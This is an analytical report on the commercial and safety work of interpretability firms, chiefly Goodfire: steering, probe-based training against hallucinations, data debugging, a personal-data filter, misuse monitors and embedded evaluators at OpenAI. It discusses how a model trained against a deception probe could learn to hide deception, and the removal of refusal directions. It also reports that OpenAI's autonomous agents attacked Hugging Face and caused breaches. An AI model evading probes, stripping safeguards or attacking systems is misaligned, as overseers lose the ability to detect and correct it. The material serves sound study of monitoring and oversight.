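| Tilde | Sieve, for rules in generated code | Companies that generate code with AI | Capability work | $8 million | Sieve is free; the firm works on efficient training |
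| Wisent | Edits and alarms from paired examples | Developers | Customization and safety assurance | £250,000–£500,000 | Free software; API price unknown |
| Reticular | Steering of protein models | Protein designers | Capability work | Undisclosed | Moved to embryo selection |
| Guide Labs | Steerling-8B and Clarity | Businesses that need explainable models | Customization and safety assurance | $9.3 million | Preview by invitation |
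| CTGT | Policy enforcement inside models | Regulated companies | Customization and safety assurance | $7.2 million | Still on offer; no public price |

The rivals' known funding totals about $25 million, a sixth of what Goodfire raised in its February 2026 round alone, so their changes of direction are weaker evidence about demand than Goodfire's. A team of two may drop a promising product because it lacks the money to wait for customers, but Goodfire had enough to keep Ember going.

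### Competing with free tools

All of these firms compete with free tools. Neuronpedia is a free website where people can browse the features of open models and try steering with them. In *Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre used an SAE from the site to build the Eiffel Tower model and found that the best steering strength was about half the usual size of the layer's activity, which others can use as a starting point. Google has released SAEs for its Gemma models, and Goodfire has released them for Llama. Wu and colleagues have published large sets of steering directions alongside AxBench. Transluce, a nonprofit, also builds tools for studying models.

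Even a custom SAE can be cheap to train. Tilde's coding SAEs took about nine hours on an A100, a common data-centre chip, which would cost $18 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Testing took longer. Each method in the Sieve comparison needed about eight hours on one graphics processor, and the probe methods needed more time to first generate examples and train the probes. Most of the cost of a custom project is therefore likely to be the time of people who can choose the features and judge the results.

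A startup can charge for that work, especially on a private model with no free SAE. It can also charge for making steering fast and dependable. Sieve ran on a standard research library that is much slower than the software used to serve models commercially, and adapting it would have taken further engineering. CTGT has advertised a job doing this sort of work on its policy engine, balancing correctness against speed and availability while many requests arrive at once.

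## Goodfire's contracts to debug, train and study customers' models

Goodfire has replaced Ember's public API with a service for companies and laboratories that train their own models. It offers to help them find out what a model has learned and change how it learns. In its February 2026 funding announcement, Goodfire promised to engage "deeply and selectively" with teams building high-stakes or frontier systems. Its researchers share a software environment with the customer's team and use it to shape models and extract scientific knowledge from them.

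This work can cost far more than Ember did. The best public evidence of the price is a podcast interview with Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, from about August 2026. The host, Nathan Labenz, described Goodfire's earlier deals with huge companies as seven-figure ones, and Balsam didn't correct him. In an earlier episode, *Don't Fight Backprop*, Labenz said Goodfire had a first wave of blue-chip customers, a couple of which had discovered the company through his podcast. Goodfire has not published what any of them paid. In May 2026 Goodfire announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, which involves an outside audit of security controls. Large buyers often demand one before they hand over confidential data or models.

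Balsam now treats steering mainly as a research tool. He called it "cheating" as a way to fix a model, but excellent for proving what causes a behaviour. His example was a question about whether someone who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. Models consistently answer yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to one neuron, which became more active as the number of drinks rose, but not active enough. Increasing its activity corrected the answer. Balsam would prefer a model whose neuron responds correctly without steering.

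He also has an explanation for the narrow range of useful settings that Ember's users found. Models often arrange related concepts along a curve, such as a circle for the days of the week. If the seven days sit evenly around a circle of radius 1, the point halfway along a straight line from Monday to Friday is only about 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. Pushing the model in a straight line can therefore put it in a state it never normally reaches, and it then produces gibberish. Goodfire gets better control by following the curve, and Balsam said this let the company set the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein.

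### Silico

Goodfire built Silico for its own researchers before selling it to others. The user gives an AI agent a research goal. The agent plans experiments, runs them across a cluster of processors, monitors their progress and returns results the user can inspect, according to *Goodfire*, a profile on the AI Engineer conference's website. Silico's tools include SAEs, probes and methods for tracing a behaviour back to training data.

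According to Goodfire's sales page, its Silico agent can break a model's activity into features to check, for example, whether a prediction rests on real biology or on a quirk of the dataset. It can also look for general faults such as undertraining, and trace individual failures before the model reaches users. Silico can help change the training data, objective or architecture so that the model learns more from fewer examples. Goodfire writes that "the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable". A customer who buys Silico for that reason is buying capability work. The claim is also a little too simple, because reading a model's internals only helps if somebody finds an improvement and tests it.

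Most of the known uses fit this description. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, has used Silico to study how to shrink the memory that a model needs for long texts. Prime Intellect, another AI infrastructure company, is using it to automate the later stages of training. It isn't known whether either company pays. In one user's training run, the model kept starting its answers with the same token, so the user edited the weights to restore variety without repeating the run. In its own research, Goodfire found that models sometimes keep writing out their reasoning after they have settled on an answer. A probe can detect this and stop the model early, which Goodfire reports saves up to 68% of tokens with little loss of accuracy.

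The price at launch was $1,000 a month per seat for enterprise customers, according to The Cognitive Revolution, with half off for the first two months. The subscription includes credits for AI tokens or processor time. Balsam estimated that the credits would cover five to ten autonomous experiments a week, which works out at $23 to $46 each. Customers who connect their own cluster pay Goodfire nothing for computing. Goodfire also offered grants, mainly to researchers in the life sciences and AI safety.

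At full price, a seat brings in $12,000 a year. To take in $10 million, Goodfire would need about 833 seats, or ten research contracts at $1 million each. The seat fee also has to cover tokens and processors, and Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire was not making significant money at this price. Labenz asked whether the seats would undercut the research contracts. Balsam expects to keep both, because skilled people get more out of agents and he considers Goodfire's researchers the most skilled in the world at this work. His argument is plausible for now, but it weakens if the agent improves as fast as he hopes.

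Goodfire restricts what subscribers may do. Balsam said that nobody should use Silico for long autonomous cybersecurity projects without talking to the company first. He did not mind users removing the refusal direction from a small open model, but would not let them remove the safeguards from a highly capable model with trillions of parameters.

It is unclear whether the subscription is still on open sale. In September 2026, the menu on Goodfire's website had a pricing page and versions of Silico for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. The menu above a November article, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), lists only the language model and life sciences products, with an invitation to talk to the team. The difference may only reflect a redesign.

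### Rewarding a model for its own doubts

Goodfire calls its larger ambition intentional design, which means using knowledge of a model's internals to guide its training. Developers usually choose some data, train the model, test the result and try again. In an essay for Goodfire on 5 February 2026, Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, compared this to steering a bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror, with a poorly connected wheel that the driver can turn only once every few hours. McGrath wants developers to watch what the model is learning and correct it as it learns.

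The best-documented example is the work on hallucinations. Reward-based training suits mathematics and code because a program can easily check the answer. A long answer about history may contain dozens of factual claims, and checking them takes a person or a strong model with web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of that checking with probes. Their method relied on earlier findings that a model's internal activity can indicate whether a claim is true even when the model can't report this accurately.

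Goodfire trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and looked them up on the web. The researchers then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activity. These probes weigh the activity at several tokens, so they are a little more elaborate than the simple probe with its single direction w. On new examples, the probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that when given one false claim and one supported claim, it gave the false one the higher score 94% of the time.

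The training itself goes through these steps:

1. Gemma answers a question. One probe marks each stretch of text that contains a checkable claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If the estimate is high, Gemma sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable reply.
3. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections. Each estimates the probability that the reply has dealt with the problem.
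4. Reinforcement learning changes Gemma's weights so that replies with high rewards become more likely.

The reward for each reply is a product:

R = L × S × p

Here p is the probe's estimate, L is a score for legibility and S is a score for staying on the subject. The original Gemma reads the reply and assigns L and S. For example, a hypothetical correction with p = 0.8, L = 1 and S = 0.5 would score 0.4. Multiplying the scores prevents Gemma from making up for gibberish with a high p. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers also pushed Gemma toward a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

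### What "halved" means

The trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when Gemma generated 32 candidate replies to each flagged claim and the system used the best one. The system first used a vote by Gemma to decide whether to correct or retract the claim, then used the probes to select from the replies that did so. The researchers split the 58% reduction into three parts, which the table shows for a hypothetical 100 hallucinations from the original model.

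| Set-up | Hallucinations left |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 100 |
| Trained Gemma on its own | 90 |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as the answer is written | 55 |
| After counting the errors that those insertions resolve | 42 |

A customer who took only the trained weights would get a 10% reduction in hallucinations. The largest gain comes from inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma is still generating it, which makes its later claims more careful. That requires running the probes whenever the model is in use. The same monitoring and insertions reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% even without reinforcement learning, which is about half of the advertised benefit. Goodfire's phrase about using interpretability "to guide model training" leaves out the monitoring and correction system that a buyer would also have to run.

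The system caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations in the main test. Of those it caught, Gemma properly corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Gemma therefore properly corrected or retracted about a third of all the hallucinations. Of the claims the probes flagged, 85% were hallucinations.

Side effects were small in most tests. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't become vaguer. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Of ten standard benchmarks, MMLU changed the most, with accuracy falling from 69.2% to 67.2%, and the other scores moved by a point or less. In rare cases, repeated insertions derailed an answer completely.

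Goodfire advertises "no degradation in standard benchmarks", which is close to the truth but leaves out MMLU. Some of the other tests may also have been too insensitive to detect a loss. In this set-up the original Gemma scored only 23.3% on a test of advanced mathematics, whereas Google had reported 83.8%. When a score is already that low for some other reason, a new problem is harder to detect.

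A more basic concern is that Prasad and colleagues trained the probes on Gemini's verdicts and then used Gemini, with the same prompts and tools, to grade the final answers. If Gemini consistently labels some true claims as false, the probes will learn the same error and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this, and a different grader would make the result stronger still.

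The claim of about 90 times lower cost comes from the same experiment. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The researchers did not run the same job using Gemini with web search, but estimated that it would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much. The $3,818 covers only computing the rewards, so it apparently leaves out the cost of the Gemini labels that the probes needed. A customer would recover that cost over a long training run but might not over a short one.

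The comparison also uses an expensive judge. A cheaper option is to have Gemma grade its own replies from 1 to 10. With 256 candidate replies, the probes' choices were correct almost 15 percentage points more often than choices based on those grades. This is the stronger commercial argument for probes, because it suggests that Gemma's internal activity contains more information about the quality of its replies than its written grades do. All of this work is aimed at improving the model's capabilities.

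### Can a model learn to hide from the probe?

Training on an internal signal worries many safety researchers. Suppose a probe reliably detects that a model is about to deceive its user, and a developer rewards the model for not triggering the probe. The model might stop deceiving, or it might keep deceiving but represent the deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. Both outcomes earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favour honesty over concealment. In the second case, the developer also loses the detector and may feel safer than before. Critics call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". They see an advantage in clumsy trial and error because nobody has optimized the model's internals to look good.

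In the hallucination work, Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by having the reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text from the student, the model being trained. The probes don't read the student's own internal activity, so it can't raise its reward by changing that activity without changing its text. It could still find wordings that produce misleading activity in the frozen copy, which is one reason for the separate scores for legibility and relevance.

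The safeguard held up in this experiment. As training went on, Gemini rated more of the student's corrections and retractions as successful, so the rising rewards reflected better replies. After training, the researchers also ran the reward probes on the student's own activity. The success rates hardly changed, so the probes evidently still worked on the student, although this test used a single training run. The probes that detect false claims were not used in the reward, so training did not directly reward the student for evading them.

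These results cover one behaviour, a 12-billion-parameter model and 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the outcome. Hallucination is also easy to check, because anyone who doubts the probe can look up the claim. A model's intentions can't be looked up, so a developer who trained against a deception probe would find it much harder to tell whether the model had stopped deceiving or had learned to hide it.

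In his essay, McGrath commits Goodfire to developing intentional design responsibly, and Balsam gave a fuller reply to the critics. He told The Cognitive Revolution that in Goodfire's own experiments, the model sometimes evades the probe and sometimes doesn't. The difference may depend on the size of the model or the method and length of training. He thinks using today's techniques on properties critical to alignment would be a bad idea, and he doubts they would prevent deception under heavy pressure to deceive. But he objects to banning the whole approach, because researchers have barely studied it and he sees no way to produce safe models without shaping their training. He also argues that monitoring alone can't be enough if future models keep learning while in use.

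Balsam's position is a better reason to experiment with steering training than to sell it. A customer who wants fewer false statements can check the result and loses little if the probe stops working. That check isn't available to a customer who wants an honest agent, and Balsam himself says the method isn't ready for that use. In both cases, the sensible precaution is to keep some probes out of training and use them only for monitoring, as in the hallucination work. Balsam said only a small part of Goodfire's research effort goes into steering training, though he expects the share to grow.

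### Finding faults in the data

A developer can also look for problems in the data before training begins. In June 2026, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* introduced a way to do this for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. A dataset may have hundreds of thousands of pairs, and nobody can read them all and predict their combined effect on the model.

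The method runs the pairs through the model before it has had any preference training. For each feature, or group of features, it computes

Δ = a(preferred) − a(rejected)

where a is how strongly the feature is active on each answer. If a feature for writing in a friendly tone has an activation of 1.8 on the preferred answer and 1.2 on the rejected one, Δ is 0.6. A positive average over many pairs predicts that training will strengthen whatever the feature represents. Goodfire's online viewer also divides Δ by its standard deviation, so that users can compare features that work on different scales. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the example gives 0.5, which counts as a medium effect. As a check against noise, the viewer splits the data in half and tests whether Δ has the same sign in both halves.

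The main demonstration used Olmo 3, a model from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes its training data, intermediate models and training recipes. Preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, especially those framed as fiction or hypothetical questions. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced part of this change to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it. The researchers could then change those examples or the training and see whether the model became safer without losing its other gains.

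They also found that preference training made Olmo more willing to write the fan fiction that one group of prompts asked for, in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The change is trivial in itself, but nobody had thought to test for it, and a standard safety test would not have covered it. A customer's large private dataset may contain equally strange material with worse consequences.

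*Where do LLM values come from*, a LessWrong post by researchers working on the same problem, calls Goodfire's study a good example of predicting the effects of training. It describes the main result as a correlation between the features that the data favour and the behaviour that changes. The correlation helps a developer decide what to check, but it doesn't guarantee that every flagged feature will change.

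Correcting the data is harder than diagnosing it. Goodfire compared removing the offending examples with adjusting the reward during training, and Balsam said that both had roughly the same effect and did roughly the same unintended damage. Ai2 puts more emphasis on keeping the wider gains. Both descriptions can be true if the damage is small, but a buyer would want to see the trade-off for its own model.

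Some evidence from outside the company is also discouraging. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, on the Alignment Forum, tested several ways to find the training examples behind an unwanted behaviour, including variants of a Goodfire method that reads internal activity. The researchers scored each of 25,000 training examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained an Olmo model and compared the result with removing examples at random. However, the examples were single good answers rather than preference pairs, so the test doesn't directly contradict the Olmo 3 result.

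Another approach starts from the finished model. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* compares OLMo 2 7B just before and after preference training. Where the two versions answer a prompt differently, the method represents the difference as a direction in the model's activity, then uses that direction to find the training examples that probably caused the change. This is useful for a customer who discovers a problem after training, though they will already have paid for that training.

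The Olmo work seems to have been a research project. Ai2 had published everything Goodfire needed, and neither organization is known to have paid the other. A commercial customer would have to provide the same material. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, said that because Olmo's training is fully reproducible, the team could change one part of it and measure the effect. A company that has only the finished weights of somebody else's model can't do that. Balsam said Goodfire has since repeated the method on models as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

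As a service, data debugging is mostly capability work because the customer wants a better model. The same analysis would be safety assurance if the customer paid for a report on what the data will teach a model, regardless of the result. The harmful-request finding would belong in such a report. Goodfire sells or supplies other work that is closer to assurance, including monitors and its assessments at OpenAI.

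### Contracts with scientists

Goodfire's other line of business depends on models that have learned something scientists don't know. McGrath had worked on a small example, a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. Goodfire now hopes to do the same with models of genomes, diseases and materials. This is capability work because it makes the customer's model more useful for research, although the product may be a scientific idea rather than a changed model.

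The best-validated result, published in *Nature*, comes from Evo 2, a model that the nonprofit Arc Institute trained on genomes. Goodfire found features in it that correspond to known biological concepts, including protein-coding stretches of DNA and the shapes that parts of a protein fold into. Biologists already understood these concepts, so the researchers could check the features against them. Balsam said that they also found the tree of life in the model's internal geometry, as they had expected. This is good evidence that the method can recover real biology, but weaker evidence that it can discover anything new. No payment from Arc is publicly known.

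Prima Mente, a healthcare startup, is the clearest case of a paying scientific customer. SiliconANGLE calls it one of Goodfire's first customers but doesn't give the contract's value. Prima Mente's model is used to detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, which consists of DNA fragments that circulate in the blood. Goodfire's researchers found that the model relies mainly on fragment length, which the scientific literature had not connected with diagnosis. Goodfire describes this as a new class of biomarkers and the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large AI model.

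The finding shows that the model relies on fragment length, but it doesn't establish that fragment length reveals Alzheimer's in patients. The length might differ between groups because of how clinics collected or stored the blood, for instance, and the model would use that difference just as readily. Neither Goodfire's announcement nor SiliconANGLE's report includes a test on new groups of patients, which doctors would need before they used the biomarker. The analysis was still useful to Prima Mente because a simple measurement such as length is much easier to test than the output of a neural network.

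Goodfire announced a genomic medicine collaboration with Mayo Clinic on 9 September 2025, which has since produced EVEE, a free online resource. EVEE uses Evo 2's internal activity to predict whether a genetic variant causes disease and to suggest how. It covers 4.2 million variants from ClinVar, a public database. Goodfire claims state-of-the-art accuracy, and *Goodfire*, the AI Engineer profile, calls the predictions research outputs, not diagnoses. Researchers can test the predictions against the many ClinVar variants with known effects, but the proposed mechanisms need laboratory work. Because EVEE is free, any income would have to come from Mayo Clinic or later customers, and it is not publicly known whether Mayo Clinic paid for any of the work.

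Radical AI, a materials science company, became a partner on 30 July 2025, according to Goodfire. Goodfire's website reports that feeding a diffusion model's internal signals back to it produced about 30% more viable candidate materials with the desired properties. The summary doesn't name a partner, but the subject matches the work with Radical AI. The figure most likely means 130 viable candidates instead of 100. The definition of "viable" matters more, because candidates that pass a computer simulation are easy to produce and many fail when a laboratory tries to make them. The website gives no laboratory results, and no payment from Radical AI is publicly known.

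Goodfire also lists two smaller debugging projects. In one, its researchers studied EchoJEPA, a model trained on ultrasound videos of the heart, to find which features capture how the heart actually moves. In the other, they helped a robotics team trace unstable behaviour to fragile features in the model controlling the robot. A company might well pay seven figures for help with such a problem, but Goodfire has not named the team.

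## Monitoring and safety assessment as paid work

A company might pay an interpretability startup to prevent harm in its own product, such as a leak of customers' addresses, or to help convince regulators or the public that its model is under control. Goodfire has taken on both kinds of work. The best-documented case is a filter for Rakuten, one of Ember's first users.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

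People write to Rakuten's AI agents in English and Japanese, and their messages can contain names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. Rakuten wanted to catch this personal data before sending the messages to other providers, according to Latent Space.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written by researchers from both companies, describes a filter built around a second, smaller model. This "sidecar", Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message but writes no reply. An SAE converts the sidecar's activity at one middle layer into the strengths of 32,768 features. A random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, then uses these strengths to decide whether each token belongs to a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

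To avoid using real customers' data, the team trained the filter on messages generated by a language model. Real messages varied more in format and length, and Goodfire had no access to them during training. The filter handled the shift to real messages better when its classifier used SAE features than when it used raw activations. This surprised the researchers, because most earlier studies had found no such advantage. They suspect that the Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support, is part of the reason. The advantage disappeared in tests on English alone.

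The probe's F1 score was 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when the researchers simply asked it to find the personal data. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall R, the share of the personal data that the filter finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Rakuten cares more about recall than precision, because a false alarm only removes harmless text, while a miss can pass on someone's address. An F1 of 96% could mean a recall anywhere from about 92% to 100%. At the bottom of that range, the filter would miss about 77 of every 1,000 items it should catch. The comparison with 51% also slightly overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe was trained on the task and the prompted model wasn't.

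Larger language models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost roughly 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 roughly 500 times as much. These ratios leave out the cheapest serious alternative, a DeBERTa model that the team fine-tuned for the task and that is much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. The DeBERTa model matched the probe at marking the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when covering at least half of an item was enough.

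Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is better in some settings. Its case for probes depends on the customer needing to detect more than one thing. Once a sidecar is running, each new probe costs almost nothing and leaves the others unchanged. To detect something new with a fine-tuned model, the customer has to retrain it, which may make it worse at its existing tasks, or run another model beside it. Probes might therefore be more useful to a bank with dozens of compliance rules than to a company that only wants to detect phone numbers.

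Rakuten deployed the filter, which Goodfire calls the first known enterprise application of SAEs as guardrails for a language model. This is better evidence of demand than a partner's name on a website, because Rakuten had alternatives and chose the probes for a job it needed done. But neither company has disclosed a price.

The filter also provides little evidence about whether Rakuten's agent is safe. It uses Llama's activity to classify what a user has written, so its output would be the same if the agent were unsafe. Rakuten bought useful protection for its customers' data, but this is different from an assessment of a model.

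### Tools for people who test models

Haize Labs came closer to assessing a model when it used feature steering for red-teaming. Goodfire says the collaboration showed that steering can expose potential vulnerabilities, and it calls auditing and red-teaming some of the most promising uses of its technology.

A failure found by steering needs a second test, because turning a feature up far enough may produce behaviour that no ordinary user could draw out of the model. If the tester can find a prompt that produces the same failure, the model's owner has something to fix. Otherwise, the result only suggests where to look for problems.

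Apollo Research was another early user of Ember. It is unclear how Apollo used the service, or whether either Apollo or Haize Labs paid for it. Any payments would have been small at list prices. A test that ran 100 million tokens through the 70B model would have earned Goodfire $190 at the later rate.

### Watching for misuse

Monitoring is more likely to provide steady income, because a company has to keep it running for as long as its model is in use. In February 2026, Goodfire listed monitors that run alongside a working model among the main uses of its platform. In October it launched a set of these monitors, built on probes.

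The monitors reportedly detected 93% of malicious hacking sessions on the open model Kimi K3. They also reportedly cut the cost of monitoring a million exchanges from about $200,000 to $185. The higher figure is presumably the cost of having a large language model read every exchange.

The value of a 93% detection rate depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million sessions are malicious, and the monitor catches 930 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent sessions, it raises 9,990 false alarms, and only about one flagged session in twelve is malicious. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, nearly half of the flagged sessions are malicious. An operator could not reasonably cut off users automatically at the 1% rate, and might hesitate even at 0.1%.

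The usual remedy is to have a more expensive judge review whatever the cheap monitor flags, which in the first case means 10,920 sessions. If each session is a single exchange and the judge costs 20 cents per exchange, as the $200,000 figure implies, the review costs $2,184. The whole system then costs about $2,370 per million exchanges, a little more than 1% of the cost of having the judge read everything. The judge can remove false alarms, but it can't catch the 70 malicious sessions that the monitor missed.

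A seller could set its price anywhere between its own cost and what the customer would otherwise pay. At a hypothetical $2,000 per million exchanges, Goodfire would need to monitor 5 billion exchanges a year to take in $10 million. That volume is plausible for a company serving large AI providers, and unlike with Ember, Goodfire wouldn't have to supply the model. But competition will probably push the price down toward cost. Probes are simple to build once someone has good labelled examples, and a large provider may have more examples of misuse than Goodfire does.

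Businesses that rent closed models can't attach probes to them, though they can screen the text with a sidecar, as Rakuten does. The sidecar can flag a suspicious request, but it can't show what the rented model is doing internally. It therefore can't replace a monitor like Goodfire's for reward hacking, which has to read the internal activity of the model being checked.

### Inside OpenAI

Goodfire's most prominent safety work began after OpenAI's autonomous AI systems attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, and two nonprofits that evaluate AI models, METR and Transluce.

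OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it arranged a broad set of them for GPT-5, on subjects including deception and offensive hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 from July 2026. The change in November was that the assessors would work inside the company and look at models during development.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Outsiders have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and it could already have done damage there. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs, and testing the model alone cannot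 check those. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. This is interpretability firms' best argument for their services, since a probe may detect something that the model's behaviour during a test does not show.

OpenAI had published its own plan for such work in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the plan relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. Each safety case includes specific claims that evidence can test, its assumptions, and the remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports the claims, whether its staff followed the conditions, and whether its training methods reward deception or cheating.

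Goodfire's assignment fits this plan only loosely. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some as the work goes on.

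Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad that OpenAI was getting the help. The comparison is fair, because Goodfire offers its other customers the same service through Silico, finding faults in training runs and helping to fix them. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, and it could do more good than a critical report that nobody acts on. But outsiders learn about it only through what Goodfire publishes.

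The other three assignments are more clearly assessments. Apollo will test four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

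| Assessor | What it examines | Payment from OpenAI | Plans for publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internals | Unclear | Findings as the work progresses |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Unclear | Two reports |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Its own findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
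| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | None, but OpenAI covers computing | One report, on released models only |

### What the assessors may publish

The assessors publish independently under the general terms, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The September principles also give a laboratory time to fix a problem before the public hears of it. The delay makes sense because a detailed account of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker, but the same rules could also hold back an embarrassing finding until it no longer matters.

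Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights, which let readers know that something is missing even when they can't find out what it is.

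Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a tighter restriction. Transluce staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars them from publishing results about such models. The full report, including any findings withheld from the public, goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Critics have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees properly, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to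 deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

An interpretability company needs access to a developer's models more than to its Slack messages. Goodfire's researchers can learn a great deal from a model's internal activity without interviewing anyone, but they can't tell from that activity alone whether OpenAI's managers saw a warning and ignored it. Judging how safely a company operates requires evidence about both its models and its employees' decisions, which is a good reason to have several assessors.

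### Who pays, and why it matters

Transluce is the only one of the four whose payment arrangement for this work is clear. The organization and its staff take no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. For Goodfire, the most important missing fact about the project is whether OpenAI is paying. If it is, Goodfire has a very valuable safety customer. Otherwise, the work may bring Goodfire research and reputation but no revenue.

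Even an assessor that accepts no fee may depend on the company it is assessing for computing, which can be a substantial subsidy. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, some millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used roughly $400,000 in API credits and had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for higher limits.

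An outside assessor also depends on the company for future access. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and the two plan a larger assessment in early 2027. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several research projects, including tests of training meant to prevent scheming. An organization whose standing depends on access has something to lose by being harsh, even if the company doesn't pay it, though these ties don't imply that Transluce or Apollo will go easy on OpenAI.

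Companies routinely pay for their own accounting audits, so payment alone doesn't make a finding worthless. A finding is more credible if the auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result and the auditor can take complaints to someone other than the managers it is examining. Transluce has the second safeguard, because it can take disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

Accountants also try to avoid auditing their own work, which is particularly hard for Goodfire. If its researchers find a fault in a training run and OpenAI adopts the correction they recommend, Goodfire would be partly grading its own advice when it later assesses whether the resulting model is safe. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its platform works. The simplest solution would be for one of OpenAI's three other assessors to test the corrected model.

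Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. OpenAI might worry about confidential information reaching a competitor, and outsiders might wonder whether Goodfire could assess Anthropic impartially. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which presumably limit how soon assessors may take certain other work.

Some of the other assessors may also sell products. Apollo invites visitors to its website to try a service called Watcher, and the site has a separate section on monitoring. An assessor that sells monitors has an incentive to find that monitoring is needed, though that finding may be correct.

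METR has used another way to make private evidence useful to the public. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. The process was designed from the start to produce a report for outsiders, and METR intends to repeat it periodically, whether or not a company has a new model to release.

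By that standard, a monitor inside a customer's product provides very little public evidence. The operator may know that the monitor caught 930 hacking sessions last month, but has no duty to publish that number or let anyone check how many sessions the monitor missed. The same monitor could support a public claim if an independent assessor chose the test cases and could report a bad result, and the operator couldn't quietly change the threshold afterwards. Those conditions add cost without making the product work better, so most customers will pay for them only if someone else requires them.

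### The $5 billion talks

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's February valuation, before settling on an assessment. According to The Information, Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were scrambling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

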